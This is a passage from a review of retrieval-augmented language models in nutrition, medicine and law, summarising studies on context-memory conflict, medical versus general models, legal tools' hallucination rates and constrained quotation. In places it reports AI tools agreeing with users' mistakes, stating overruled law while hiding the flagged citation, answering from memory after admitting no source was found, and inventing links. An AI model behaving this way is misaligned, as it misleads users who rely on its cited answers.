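Abbas and colleagues suggest that models above 14 billion parameters might answer from memory more often, but they didn't test any. Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives reason to doubt that suggestion. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a single sentence that contradicted what they had learned in training about 98% to 99% of the time. When told to use only the document, these three models, along with two large open models, followed it essentially every time.

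The models followed the new document less often when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 did so 84% of the time, and Claude 85%. This could matter for a chatbot that answers from memory before retrieving anything. The study used short invented statements and no citations, so it doesn't show how often these models would cite a passage they didn't use.

Real documents may also be more persuasive than edited ones. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, gave several older models real passages that corrected their mistakes. The models kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that models rarely rejected real retrieved text, and warned that artificial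 passages distort such measurements.

The rates from edited dates are therefore probably too high for real passages in general. They may be too high by less for well-known guideline figures, because the models in the study by Kortukov and colleagues initially gave wrong answers and may not have been confident in those answers.

### A closed dietary or medical collection

In a closed collection of guidelines, the model's memory and the documents usually agree, so citing a page the model didn't use does the reader little harm. Substitution can't show which source the model used when they agree, since both give the same number. It does show which one the model follows when they differ, and a developer needs to know that before a guideline changes.

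Widely published limits are probably at greater risk than obscure facts, because the 7-billion-parameter model used memory over four times as often for numbers it already knew. Fine-tuning a model on the same guidelines that it retrieves could increase the risk by strengthening its memory of them. Abbas and colleagues didn't test this, but that effect would fit the finding that the Brazilian health model didn't benefit from retrieved passages on true/false statements after continued pretraining.

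Giving an old limit while citing the revised page is more harmful than giving an answer that matches the page by luck, but it is easier to catch, because a program can check whether each number in an answer appears in the cited passage. The check misses the error if the old number is still on the page for another reason. The American Heart Association's page contains both 2,300 and 1,500, so an answer that wrongly gave 1,500 as the maximum would pass. Kortukov and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if it appeared somewhere in the passage.

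Many guideline revisions change more than a number. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines, giving each model the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully included only 77.9% of them in its advice.

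Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, sometimes left out important conditions, and it kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase how often it included the whole change. The old recommendation was in the prompt, so the outdated content may have come from there rather than from memory. A collection that keeps both editions of a guideline would create the same situation, which is a good reason to remove the old one.

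A developer can run the substitution test before release, without a detector that works on live answers. The developer should change important numbers by plausible amounts in a separate copy of the collection, then check every title and table for original numbers that were missed. With 200 usable questions, a measured rate of 8% would have a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt, since both affected the rate in these experiments.

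## Specialised models compared with general ones in diet and medicine

Both dietary systems built on Llama 3-70B did better than the plain model on the same 30 questions. Those tests were too small, and differed in too many other ways, to show how much the specialised material contributed. Larger comparisons exist in medicine because developers have released many medical models alongside the general models they started from.

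### Medical models and their base models

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven open medical models with the general models that developers had trained further on medical text, mostly from PubMed, to make them. Both models in each pair answered multiple-choice questions from 13 datasets, including medical licensing exams and a set on nutrition.

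The team chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 question formats and 10 sets of worked examples, and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy, and counted a win or loss only if the interval excluded zero. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

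BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more comparisons than it lost both with and without worked examples in the prompt, but neither it nor its base model scored well. Meditron-7B, whose extra training included clinical guidelines, lost 77% of its comparisons when the prompt had worked examples.

Developers had reported much better results, and Jeong and colleagues showed how the method of comparison could produce them. They chose a prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or loss. With no worked examples in the prompt, this raised the medical models' win rate from 9.4% to 70.5%. For one pair of models, the best prompt formats on a set of clinical questions differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

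*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, added three medical models and questions about real clinical notes. The team also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test tasks to see whether medical training gave a better starting point. The table combines results from both versions, shown as percentages of comparisons. The comparisons in the first four rows used three worked examples.

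| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge, output limited to answer letters | 11.2 | 74.1 | 14.7 |
| Clinical notes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes, output limited to answer letters | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| Medical knowledge, both models fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

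Many of the losses on medical knowledge seem to come from answer format. When software allowed the models to write only an answer letter, the share of losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%. The extra training probably harmed some models' ability to answer in the required form more than their medical knowledge. The results on clinical notes before fine-tuning are less certain because they rest on only 30 comparisons.

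After medical and general models were both fine-tuned on the task, the medical models never did significantly worse on medical knowledge, but they scored only 1.6 percentage points higher on average. On clinical notes, the two kinds of model almost never performed differently.

The gains were probably small because common pretraining collections include PubMed, so the base models had already been trained on much of the same material. Continued pretraining on the Brazilian health guidelines brought a much larger gain, presumably because the original model had little information about them. Training on local or private documents is therefore likely to help more than training on published research. But these results measure only accuracy, not whether a medical model is better at keeping to its sources or citing them.

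### Newer medical models

The training of medical models has changed since then. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models that combine continued pretraining, fine-tuning on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning.

Newer medical models compare better with general ones. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including six recent medical ones, on up to 30 medical benchmarks and found that medical training improved results on nearly all the benchmarks. They used the same prompt for every model on each benchmark, which Jeong and colleagues warned against. But the *Medmarks* grading program accepted correct answers in several formats, so formatting probably had less influence on the result.

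General models still led overall. The top five models on tasks with definite answers were all general ones, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Baichuan M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, came eighth with an average win rate of 0.598, just behind a general Qwen3 model of the same size at 0.603. On open-ended tasks, which other language models graded, Baichuan M3 led Qwen3 by 0.568 to 0.516.

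Other tests are less favourable to medical models:

- *Clinical cases.* *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models consistently did better. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while Google's medical model MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%. This says little about the effect of medical training, because GPT-5.2 isn't MedGemma's base model.
- *HIV care.* In *HIVMedQA* (2025), MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than general ones.
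- *Medical jargon.* *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, with its general counterpart. UltraMedical did worse on both tests and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

Choosing a recent medical model may well help someone who must run a small model on a hospital computer, but it probably won't help someone who can use the best general model.

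A specialised product can also do more than a specialised model, for example by searching medical literature. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians who didn't know which system wrote each answer rated OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, as more accurate, better sourced and easier to verify than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from OpenEvidence users. In an earlier study that used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT users, the general tools did better on several measures. Both results could be right, since people may bring each tool the kind of question it handles well.

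### A health coach with and without fine-tuning

None of these comparisons separates the benefit of retrieval from that of fine-tuning. In *Adaptive Behavioral Alignment of RAG-Based Health Coaching Agent Through Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a May 2026 workshop, Haveri and Liga tried to separate the two by giving a retrieval system two versions of the same language model.

The system drew on 150 web pages about nutrition and wellbeing from organisations such as the World Health Organization and the American Heart Association. For each question, it put the five closest passages in the prompt. One version used plain Llama 3 8B, and the other used the same model after QLoRA fine-tuning on about 1,000 question-answer pairs. A language model had rewritten most of these pairs in the voice of a warm health coach who used bullet points, included a safety disclaimer and refused to diagnose.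 Fine-tuning was meant to teach the model this behaviour, while the passages supplied the facts.

Haveri and Liga asked both versions 380 questions and scored the answers with RAGAS, a set of automatic measures, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Six people also rated 38 answers from each version on a scale of 1 to 5. Four of them were graduate students, and the paper doesn't describe any of the six as a dietitian or doctor. In this study, an answer is "faithful" if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not the model used them.

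| Measure | Retrieval only | Retrieval plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, automatic (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Answer relevancy, automatic (0–1) | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Context precision, automatic (0–1) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Context recall, automatic (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Faithfulness, human (1–5) | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Helpfulness, human (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.56 |
| Safety, human (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.53 |
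| Coaching style, human (1–5) | 4.44 | 4.81 |

The evidence that fine-tuning made answers better supported is weak. Context precision and context recall normally measure the retrieved passages rather than the answer, and both versions used the same search, so these scores should have stayed the same, but they rose by 0.03 and 0.08. The automatic faithfulness score rose by 0.05, which is between those two unexplained increases, so it may also have risen because of the judge or the scoring procedure.

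The perfect human score for faithfulness isn't convincing either. All six raters gave all 38 answers a 5, while the automatic judge's faithfulness score on the full set was only 0.84. Haveri and Liga also say they inspected the model's answers and kept improving the model until it stopped adding unsupported material. If they did this with the test questions, the score doesn't show how faithful the model would be on new ones.

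Style and safety are more likely to have improved, since the training examples taught both directly. But the raters agreed least about style. Helpfulness scores rose partly because Haveri and Liga told raters between the two rounds not to mark down answers that admitted a lack of information.

Answer relevancy fell, which Haveri and Liga attribute mainly to the fine-tuned model refusing dangerous questions, such as those about stroke symptoms. This explanation is plausible, and a lower score is a good sign in those cases. Reporting relevancy separately for safe and dangerous questions would have shown whether refusals caused most of the drop. They also attribute the drop to RAGAS relying on exact word matching, but this doesn't fit their own description of RAGAS as using a language model as judge.

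In one test, Haveri and Liga added invented facts about "Blue Bananas of Albania" to the collection. When the facts were in informal prose, the fine-tuned model called the text insufficient or unreliable and didn't use it. When they rewrote the same facts as a medical abstract, the model accepted them. A model that judges reliability by style could ignore a plainly written patient leaflet and trust an outdated paper. Haveri and Liga attribute this behaviour to fine-tuning, but they report no result for the model without fine-tuning, which might have done the same.

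### Estimating nutrients

Fine-tuning has produced much larger gains on tasks whose answer is a single number, such as the amount of protein in a meal, than on giving advice, where many different answers can be good.

In *Large language models in food and nutrition science*, Gjorgjevikj, Martinc and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FoodyLLM on 225,000 question-answer pairs to estimate the nutrients in a recipe, assign traffic-light labels (red, amber or green for nutrients such as fat and salt), and link food names to entries in a standard vocabulary. They compared it with general models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0, which received at most a few examples.

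| Task | Measure | General models | FoodyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients in a recipe | Accuracy | 0.43–0.63 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Traffic-light labels | Macro F1 | 0.46–0.80 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Linking foods, artificial text | Macro F1 | 0.33–0.44 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Linking foods, real text | Macro F1 | 0.24–0.51 | 0.67–0.84 |

FoodyLLM did noticeably worse at linking foods in real text than in artificial text, so some of its advantage came from test material that resembled its training data. Gemini 2.0 is also several generations old.

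Carrillo-Larco (2025), in *LLMs for energy and macronutrients estimation using only text data*, fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on a much smaller training set of 1,129 food lists. The data came from NHANES, a US health survey in which trained interviewers ask people what they ate over the past 24 hours. Each list gave one teenager's foods with weights in grams, such as "BREAD, WHITE (26)", and the model had to estimate the day's total energy and five nutrients. The prompt included ten worked examples both before and after fine-tuning.

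The table gives the average size of the error on one set of about 1,000 teenagers, along with average intake in the whole sample.

| | Average intake | Error before fine-tuning | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kcal) | 1,957 | 652 | 181 |
| Protein (g) | 73.8 | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| Carbohydrate (g) | 251.8 | 94.3 | 29.8 |
| Sugar (g) | 114.4 | 51.5 | 16.9 |
| Fibre (g) | 13.6 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
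| Fat (g) | 74.3 | 28.3 | 9.1 |

With fine-tuning, the energy error fell from about a third of average intake to about 9%. It ranged from 171 to 191 kilocalories across the nine test sets. Before fine-tuning, the model was hardly better than predicting the average for everyone (R² = 0.105, compared with 0.938 afterwards).

This is a real improvement, but an ordinary program could do the same job better. The survey's food descriptions correspond to codes in a US government database, and the totals used as correct answers come from the survey's own calculations. A program could look up each food, multiply by its weight and add the results, with almost no error. It could also assign the traffic-light labels, which follow from fixed cut-offs once the nutrients are known. A language model would be more useful if people described their meals in their own words ("a couple of slices of toast"), which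 Carrillo-Larco didn't test.

Clear targets also help outside nutrition. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) reports that several medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat the best general model in its comparison at assigning diagnosis codes to patient records, at much lower cost.

These results show that fine-tuning can teach a model to estimate nutrients when it is trained on requests for nutrient estimates. Nakamura and colleagues instead used requests for advice to train their chatbot on Japan's food tables.

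### When dietary guidelines conflict

General models have done well on dietitians' exam questions for some time. In *Accuracy and Consistency of LLMs in the Registered Dietitian Exam*, Azimi, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1,050 questions, and the models scored between 88% and 95% depending on the prompt. Compared with a plain prompt, adding retrieved nutrition texts raised GPT-4o's score by 0.9 points but lowered the other two models' scores by about a point each. With scores this high, a specialised model had little room to do better, at least on questions with one textbook answer.

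Patients with several diseases are harder to advise on diet, because each disease has its own guideline and the guidelines can conflict. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (October 2026), Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues tested nine models on 76 invented patients, described in both English and Turkish. Each patient had one, two or three of six conditions: type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. Each model had to set daily targets, write a one-day meal plan and explain what the patient should avoid.

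The team wrote a checklist for each patient, based on published guidelines and on rules that a dietitian had reviewed. Some items tested whether the answer resolved a conflict between guidelines, and only a full resolution counted toward the conflict score. A panel of three or four language models graded each answer, and none graded a model from its own developer. The dietitian marked 300 items without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 90% of them.

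| Model | Checklist covered, English / Turkish (%) | Conflicts fully resolved, English / Turkish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 / 92 | 89 / 86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 / 90 | 80 / 83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87 / 87 | 75 / 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 / 83 | 67 / 64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85 / 85 | 64 / 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 / 86 | 64 / 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 / 44 | 5 / 0 |
| Cosmos-8B (adapted to Turkish) | 39 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
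| Trendyol-LLM-7B (adapted to Turkish) | 27 / 26 | 0 / 0 |

The five proprietary models covered 81% to 92% of the checklist and fully resolved 57% to 89% of the conflicts. The team ran them on a "low" reasoning setting, so they might do better with more time to reason. Llama 3.3 70B, a later relative of the model used in the two earlier dietary systems, resolved almost none of the conflicts.

The two small Turkish models still performed poorly despite being trained on Turkish text. They scored lowest even on cultural fit, which includes suggesting Turkish foods and household measures. They are far smaller than the leading models, and the study didn't test their base models, so the Turkish training may have helped them a little.

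#### What one guideline can't settle

One patient in the study is a 46-year-old woman with obesity and chronic kidney disease. The study's protein target for obesity alone is 1.0 to 1.5 grams per kilogram of adjusted weight, or about 67 to 100 grams a day for her. The target for her kidney disease is only 0.55 to 0.8 grams per kilogram, or 37 to 53 grams a day. According to the checklist, the kidney limit takes priority, and she should lose weight gradually while someone monitors her for malnutrition.

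A system restricted to an obesity guideline with this target would recommend up to 100 grams, nearly twice her kidney limit. The advice would be bad for her even if the citation were accurate and the model had really used the passage. Telling the model to abstain when the sources don't settle the question might not help, because the obesity guideline appears to settle it. The model would need to know from somewhere else that kidney disease changes the answer. A system restricted to a kidney guideline would do better on protein but might have little to offer on weight loss.

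Adding both guidelines to the collection would give the model both ranges. It would still need a rule for choosing between them, which the guidelines may not contain. Göz and colleagues suggest testing whether access to the relevant guidelines improves conflict resolution, but they haven't done so yet. In the meantime, a developer with a single-guideline system could have a program check the patient's diagnoses first and refer anyone with a condition the guideline doesn't cover to a dietitian.

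General models make mistakes on these cases too. GPT-6 Luna gave this patient a suitable protein target of about 50 grams but set her energy intake at 1,500 kilocalories, below the study's range of 1,668 to 1,868. Two of the three judges considered the low energy target a serious safety problem. The ranges are partly the study's own choices, so another dietitian might accept a different figure.

### A trial with real users

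Good answers don't necessarily change what people eat. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, ran a randomised trial of a diet chatbot that 81 people completed over seven weeks in 2024. All of them recorded their meals in an app, and the chatbot commented on their intake. The team assigned them to three versions:

- **Basic** (26 people) used fixed message templates.
- **Rephrased** (27 people) used Llama 3 8B to vary the wording of those messages.
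- **Full** (28 people) added counselling from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

The counselling model was trained on about 2,400 descriptions of struggles with food, such as eating more under stress, and roughly 100,000 supportive replies that experts had checked. Of the six models the team fine-tuned for counselling, it scored best on two of three measures of similarity to the experts' replies. In earlier testing, crowd workers preferred about 65% of the rephrased messages to the originals.

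Neither feature consistently benefited users. People in the full group moved 3.3 percentage points closer to their calorie goals between the first and last weeks, compared with 0.6 points in the basic group, but the difference in trend wasn't significant (p = 0.38). The full group improved significantly more than the rephrased group on carbohydrate, but this was the only significant result in 18 comparisons on energy and nutrients, and chance alone would produce about one. Mood didn't differ significantly between the groups.

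By the end, the full group used the chatbot 5.1 days a week, compared with 4.4 for the basic group, and the difference in trend was significant. But the chatbot offered the full group counselling every Friday, which may explain the whole difference.

Some users liked the supportive tone, while others found the advice generic or even counterproductive. One objected to a message that presented snacking as a way to give the body energy. The training replies were often generic, so a model that imitated them would score well on similarity but still give dull advice. The counselling model also didn't have access to the users' food diaries, although the rest of the chatbot did.

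With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and seven weeks may be too short for eating habits to change. No group received counselling from a general model without fine-tuning, so the trial can't show whether specialisation made the counselling better or worse. It shows only that good scores on text similarity were a poor guide to whether the chatbot would help.

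## Closed legal databases and forced quotation

Legal publishers can restrict a model to a much larger set of sources than any of the dietary developers used. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research and hold vast collections of court decisions, statutes and commentary. From late 2023, both companies released RAG tools that draw on these collections. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

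### Three legal tools and 202 questions

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in spring 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand so that the results couldn't influence which questions they chose. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

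The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. On a sample of 48 answers, a separate grader agreed with the original grades 85% of the time (kappa 0.77).

| Tool | What it searches | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
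| Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers | 20 | 62 | about 17 |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it didn't fully answer most questions. Among complete answers, its hallucination rate was about 46%, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

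Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement was enough to count against an answer. If Lexis+ AI kept the same error rate per word, it would hallucinate in about 26% of answers as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap in their hallucination rates.

### How genuine documents lead to wrong answers

An answer can be wrong even if every document it draws on is real. A court's holding is its decision on the legal question in front of it, but the written opinion also describes the facts, both sides' arguments and earlier cases, so many of its sentences aren't statements of current law. A later court can also overrule a holding, while the old opinion stays in the database.

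The search may find the wrong document. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. They also asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. Finding the right document required some legal reasoning before the search began.

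The model may also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. It also attributed a defendant's statement about players' property rights to the court in a case about the online game Second Life.

The law may also have changed. Lexis+ AI relied on *Arturo D.*, a California decision that allowed police to search a car when the driver couldn't produce identification. It cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* An entailment model could well accept this citation, because a court usually describes a decision before overruling it. The cited passage must therefore state the law that applies, as well as support the claim in the sense used so far.

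The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing a legal answer by whether a source justifies the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case.

The graders judged what contributed to each hallucinated answer. The table gives the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers that had each cause, and some answers had more than one.

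| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| A source that doesn't apply | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Better search would probably help Lexis+ AI the most. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then drew the wrong conclusion from them, which a better collection wouldn't fix.

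Filtering out bad citations can make errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, readers saw the overruled rule without the flag that would have warned them about it.

Lawyers have met the same problem in practice. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a 2025 interview study, a public defender described Westlaw and Lexis tools that often cite real cases for principles the cases don't contain. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools, so it doesn't show how many of these errors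 came from closed ones.

### The publishers' replies

*AI on Trial* reports Thomson Reuters's reply that it hadn't built Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions outside its content. That is a reasonable explanation for many of the incomplete answers. The researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool, which was better suited to their questions, and the company had refused. They added it to the study once they had access.

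After the Westlaw result, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote for Thomson Reuters that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of question customers ask. He suggested that the study used types of question the company rarely or never sees. Magesh and colleagues agree that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use, because they deliberately chose difficult questions. But hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, the kind these tools are mainly used for. Dahn's reply doesn't include the company's test questions, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

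LexisNexis defended a narrower claim in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which describes the company's promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink, and that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. The promise therefore covers only whether the cited document exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

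### Later tests

Both publishers have released newer products since the study, and there seems to be no comparable public test of them. Their output still needs checking. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel in April 2026.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT on 200 research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, where its access to the open web helped. When it couldn't find a judgment, it sometimes said so but then answered from memory.

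This suggests that a closed legal database improves citations more than it improves answers. But the market leaders were missing from the benchmark, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

Answers drawn from closed collections much smaller than Westlaw's can still contain unsupported claims. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems, which combined two search methods with four language models, on the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code in French. They checked each claim in the answers to 317 questions.

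The best system, which used GPT-5 and keyword search, had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers. The worst rates were 48% and 46%, both with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer, and only 1.5% of them were faulty, but a lawyer would have to check all 18 to find any faulty ones.

Switching GPT-5 to semantic search raised the share of faulty GDPR answers from 20% to 36%. Only 5% of the answers contained a contradicted claim, so most of the faults were claims the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. These rates need some caution because, on the civil code, the best system's rate for contradicted claims alone is 17%, twice its rate for unsupported and contradicted claims combined. This is impossible if both counts use the same labels.

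### Forcing the model to quote

Another way to restrict sources is to control the words of the answer. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed a method called constrained hybrid decoding, with aircraft maintenance manuals in mind. The model writes its own sentences, but anything it puts in square brackets has to be an exact quotation:

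1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket.
2. Software then finds every token that would continue an exact, unbroken stretch of one of the retrieved passages. It looks these up in a suffix tree, an index of all the possible continuations.
3. The software blocks every other token except the closing bracket. The model chooses among the remaining tokens using its own probabilities.
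4. After the closing bracket, the model writes freely again. It can't end the answer inside a quotation, and the software closes the bracket if no continuation exists.

In symbols, the software replaces the model's score l(v) for each token v with

l′(v) = l(v) if v is a valid continuation or the closing bracket, and −∞ otherwise.

A score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero. Suppose the system has retrieved two invented passages, and treat each word or number as one token:

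- **Passage A:** "For adults with heart failure, limit fluids to 1.5 litres a day."
- **Passage B:** "Most adults should limit sodium to less than 2,300 milligrams a day."

| Quoted so far | What the model can write next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any word in either passage, or the closing bracket |
| limit | "fluids", "sodium" or the closing bracket |
| limit fluids | "to" or the closing bracket |
| limit fluids to | "1.5" or the closing bracket |

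In the last row, the software blocks "less" because that word follows "sodium to" in passage B, not "fluids to". While writing inside the brackets, the model therefore can't change 1.5 litres to a figure from its training data.

#### What it improves and what it costs

Signé and colleagues compared their method with SEMQA, which also has the model put quotations in brackets but doesn't control what it writes there. The table gives averages over four question sets, with SEMQA's result first in each cell. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

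| Model | Quotations that were exact (%) | Quoted answers that matched the key exactly (%) | ROUGE-L | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 → 100.0 | 20.1 → 21.4 | 0.447 → 0.445 | 1.3 → 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9 → 98.5 | 24.1 → 28.4 | 0.435 → 0.444 | 1.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1 → 100.0 | 32.8 → 32.6 | 0.472 → 0.461 | 1.3 → 2.9 |

The guarantee mostly held. The few failures apparently came from tokens that combined the opening bracket with a letter, such as "[S", which didn't trigger the constraint. Without the constraint, Mistral Nemo's quotations were exact only 37% of the time on one set of medical questions, so a reader can't assume that text a model puts in quotation marks matches the source.

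The effect on correctness is small. Exact matches rose clearly only for Mistral Nemo, and a score that counts partial overlap fell slightly for all three models. The largest gains came on a medical set whose passages averaged only five tokens, about the length of an answer, so they don't show that the method helps a model find the right sentence in a guideline. When the team added four irrelevant passages to questions about aviation and space, Mistral Nemo had fewer exact matches with the constraint (26%) than without it (30%).

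Fluency hardly changed, at least by these automatic measures. The main drawback was that the constraint slowed answers, and the delay grew with the amount of text. With the four extra passages, Llama took 4.2 seconds per answer with the constraint and 0.8 without it. For a fixed collection, a developer could perhaps build the index in advance.

More simply, the system could let the model write its answer and then search the passages for each quotation. This would catch the same inexact quotations, but the system would have to delete them or try again.

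### An exact quotation with its condition missing

Suppose a healthy person who works outdoors asks how much to drink each day, and the system retrieves the two invented passages. Here are some answers the constraint allows:

| Answer | Exact quotation? | Faithful to the passages? |
|---|---|---|
| You should [limit fluids to 1.5 litres a day]. | Yes | No, the condition is missing |
| [Most adults should] [limit fluids to 1.5 litres a day]. | Yes, both parts | No, it joins two unrelated passages |
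| If you get kidney stones, [limit fluids to 1.5 litres a day]. | Yes | No, the model added its own condition |
| [For adults with heart failure, limit fluids to 1.5 litres a day]. | Yes | Yes |

The first answer could be harmful, because someone working in the heat may need far more than 1.5 litres. It is also more persuasive than a paraphrase, because a reader who checks the source will find those exact words. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still decides which words to quote.

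A developer could require each quotation to consist of whole sentences, which would rule out the first three answers. But the condition might be in a heading ("Advice for people with heart failure") or in the previous sentence, so the developer would need to include those too. An entailment check might also catch the missing condition if it compares the answer with the whole passage, but the answer will pass if the check uses only the quoted words.

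In law, even a full-sentence quotation may mislead. A Lexis+ AI user received an answer, citing *Byrd v. State*, that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour. The opinion describes that law, but the court struck it down in the same case, so an exact quotation of the description would have been just as misleading.

### When a model can cite any link

Many commercial systems search the open web and can write any address as a citation. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 links from ten such systems. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open, depending on the system. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. These invented links made up 3% to 13% of all links.

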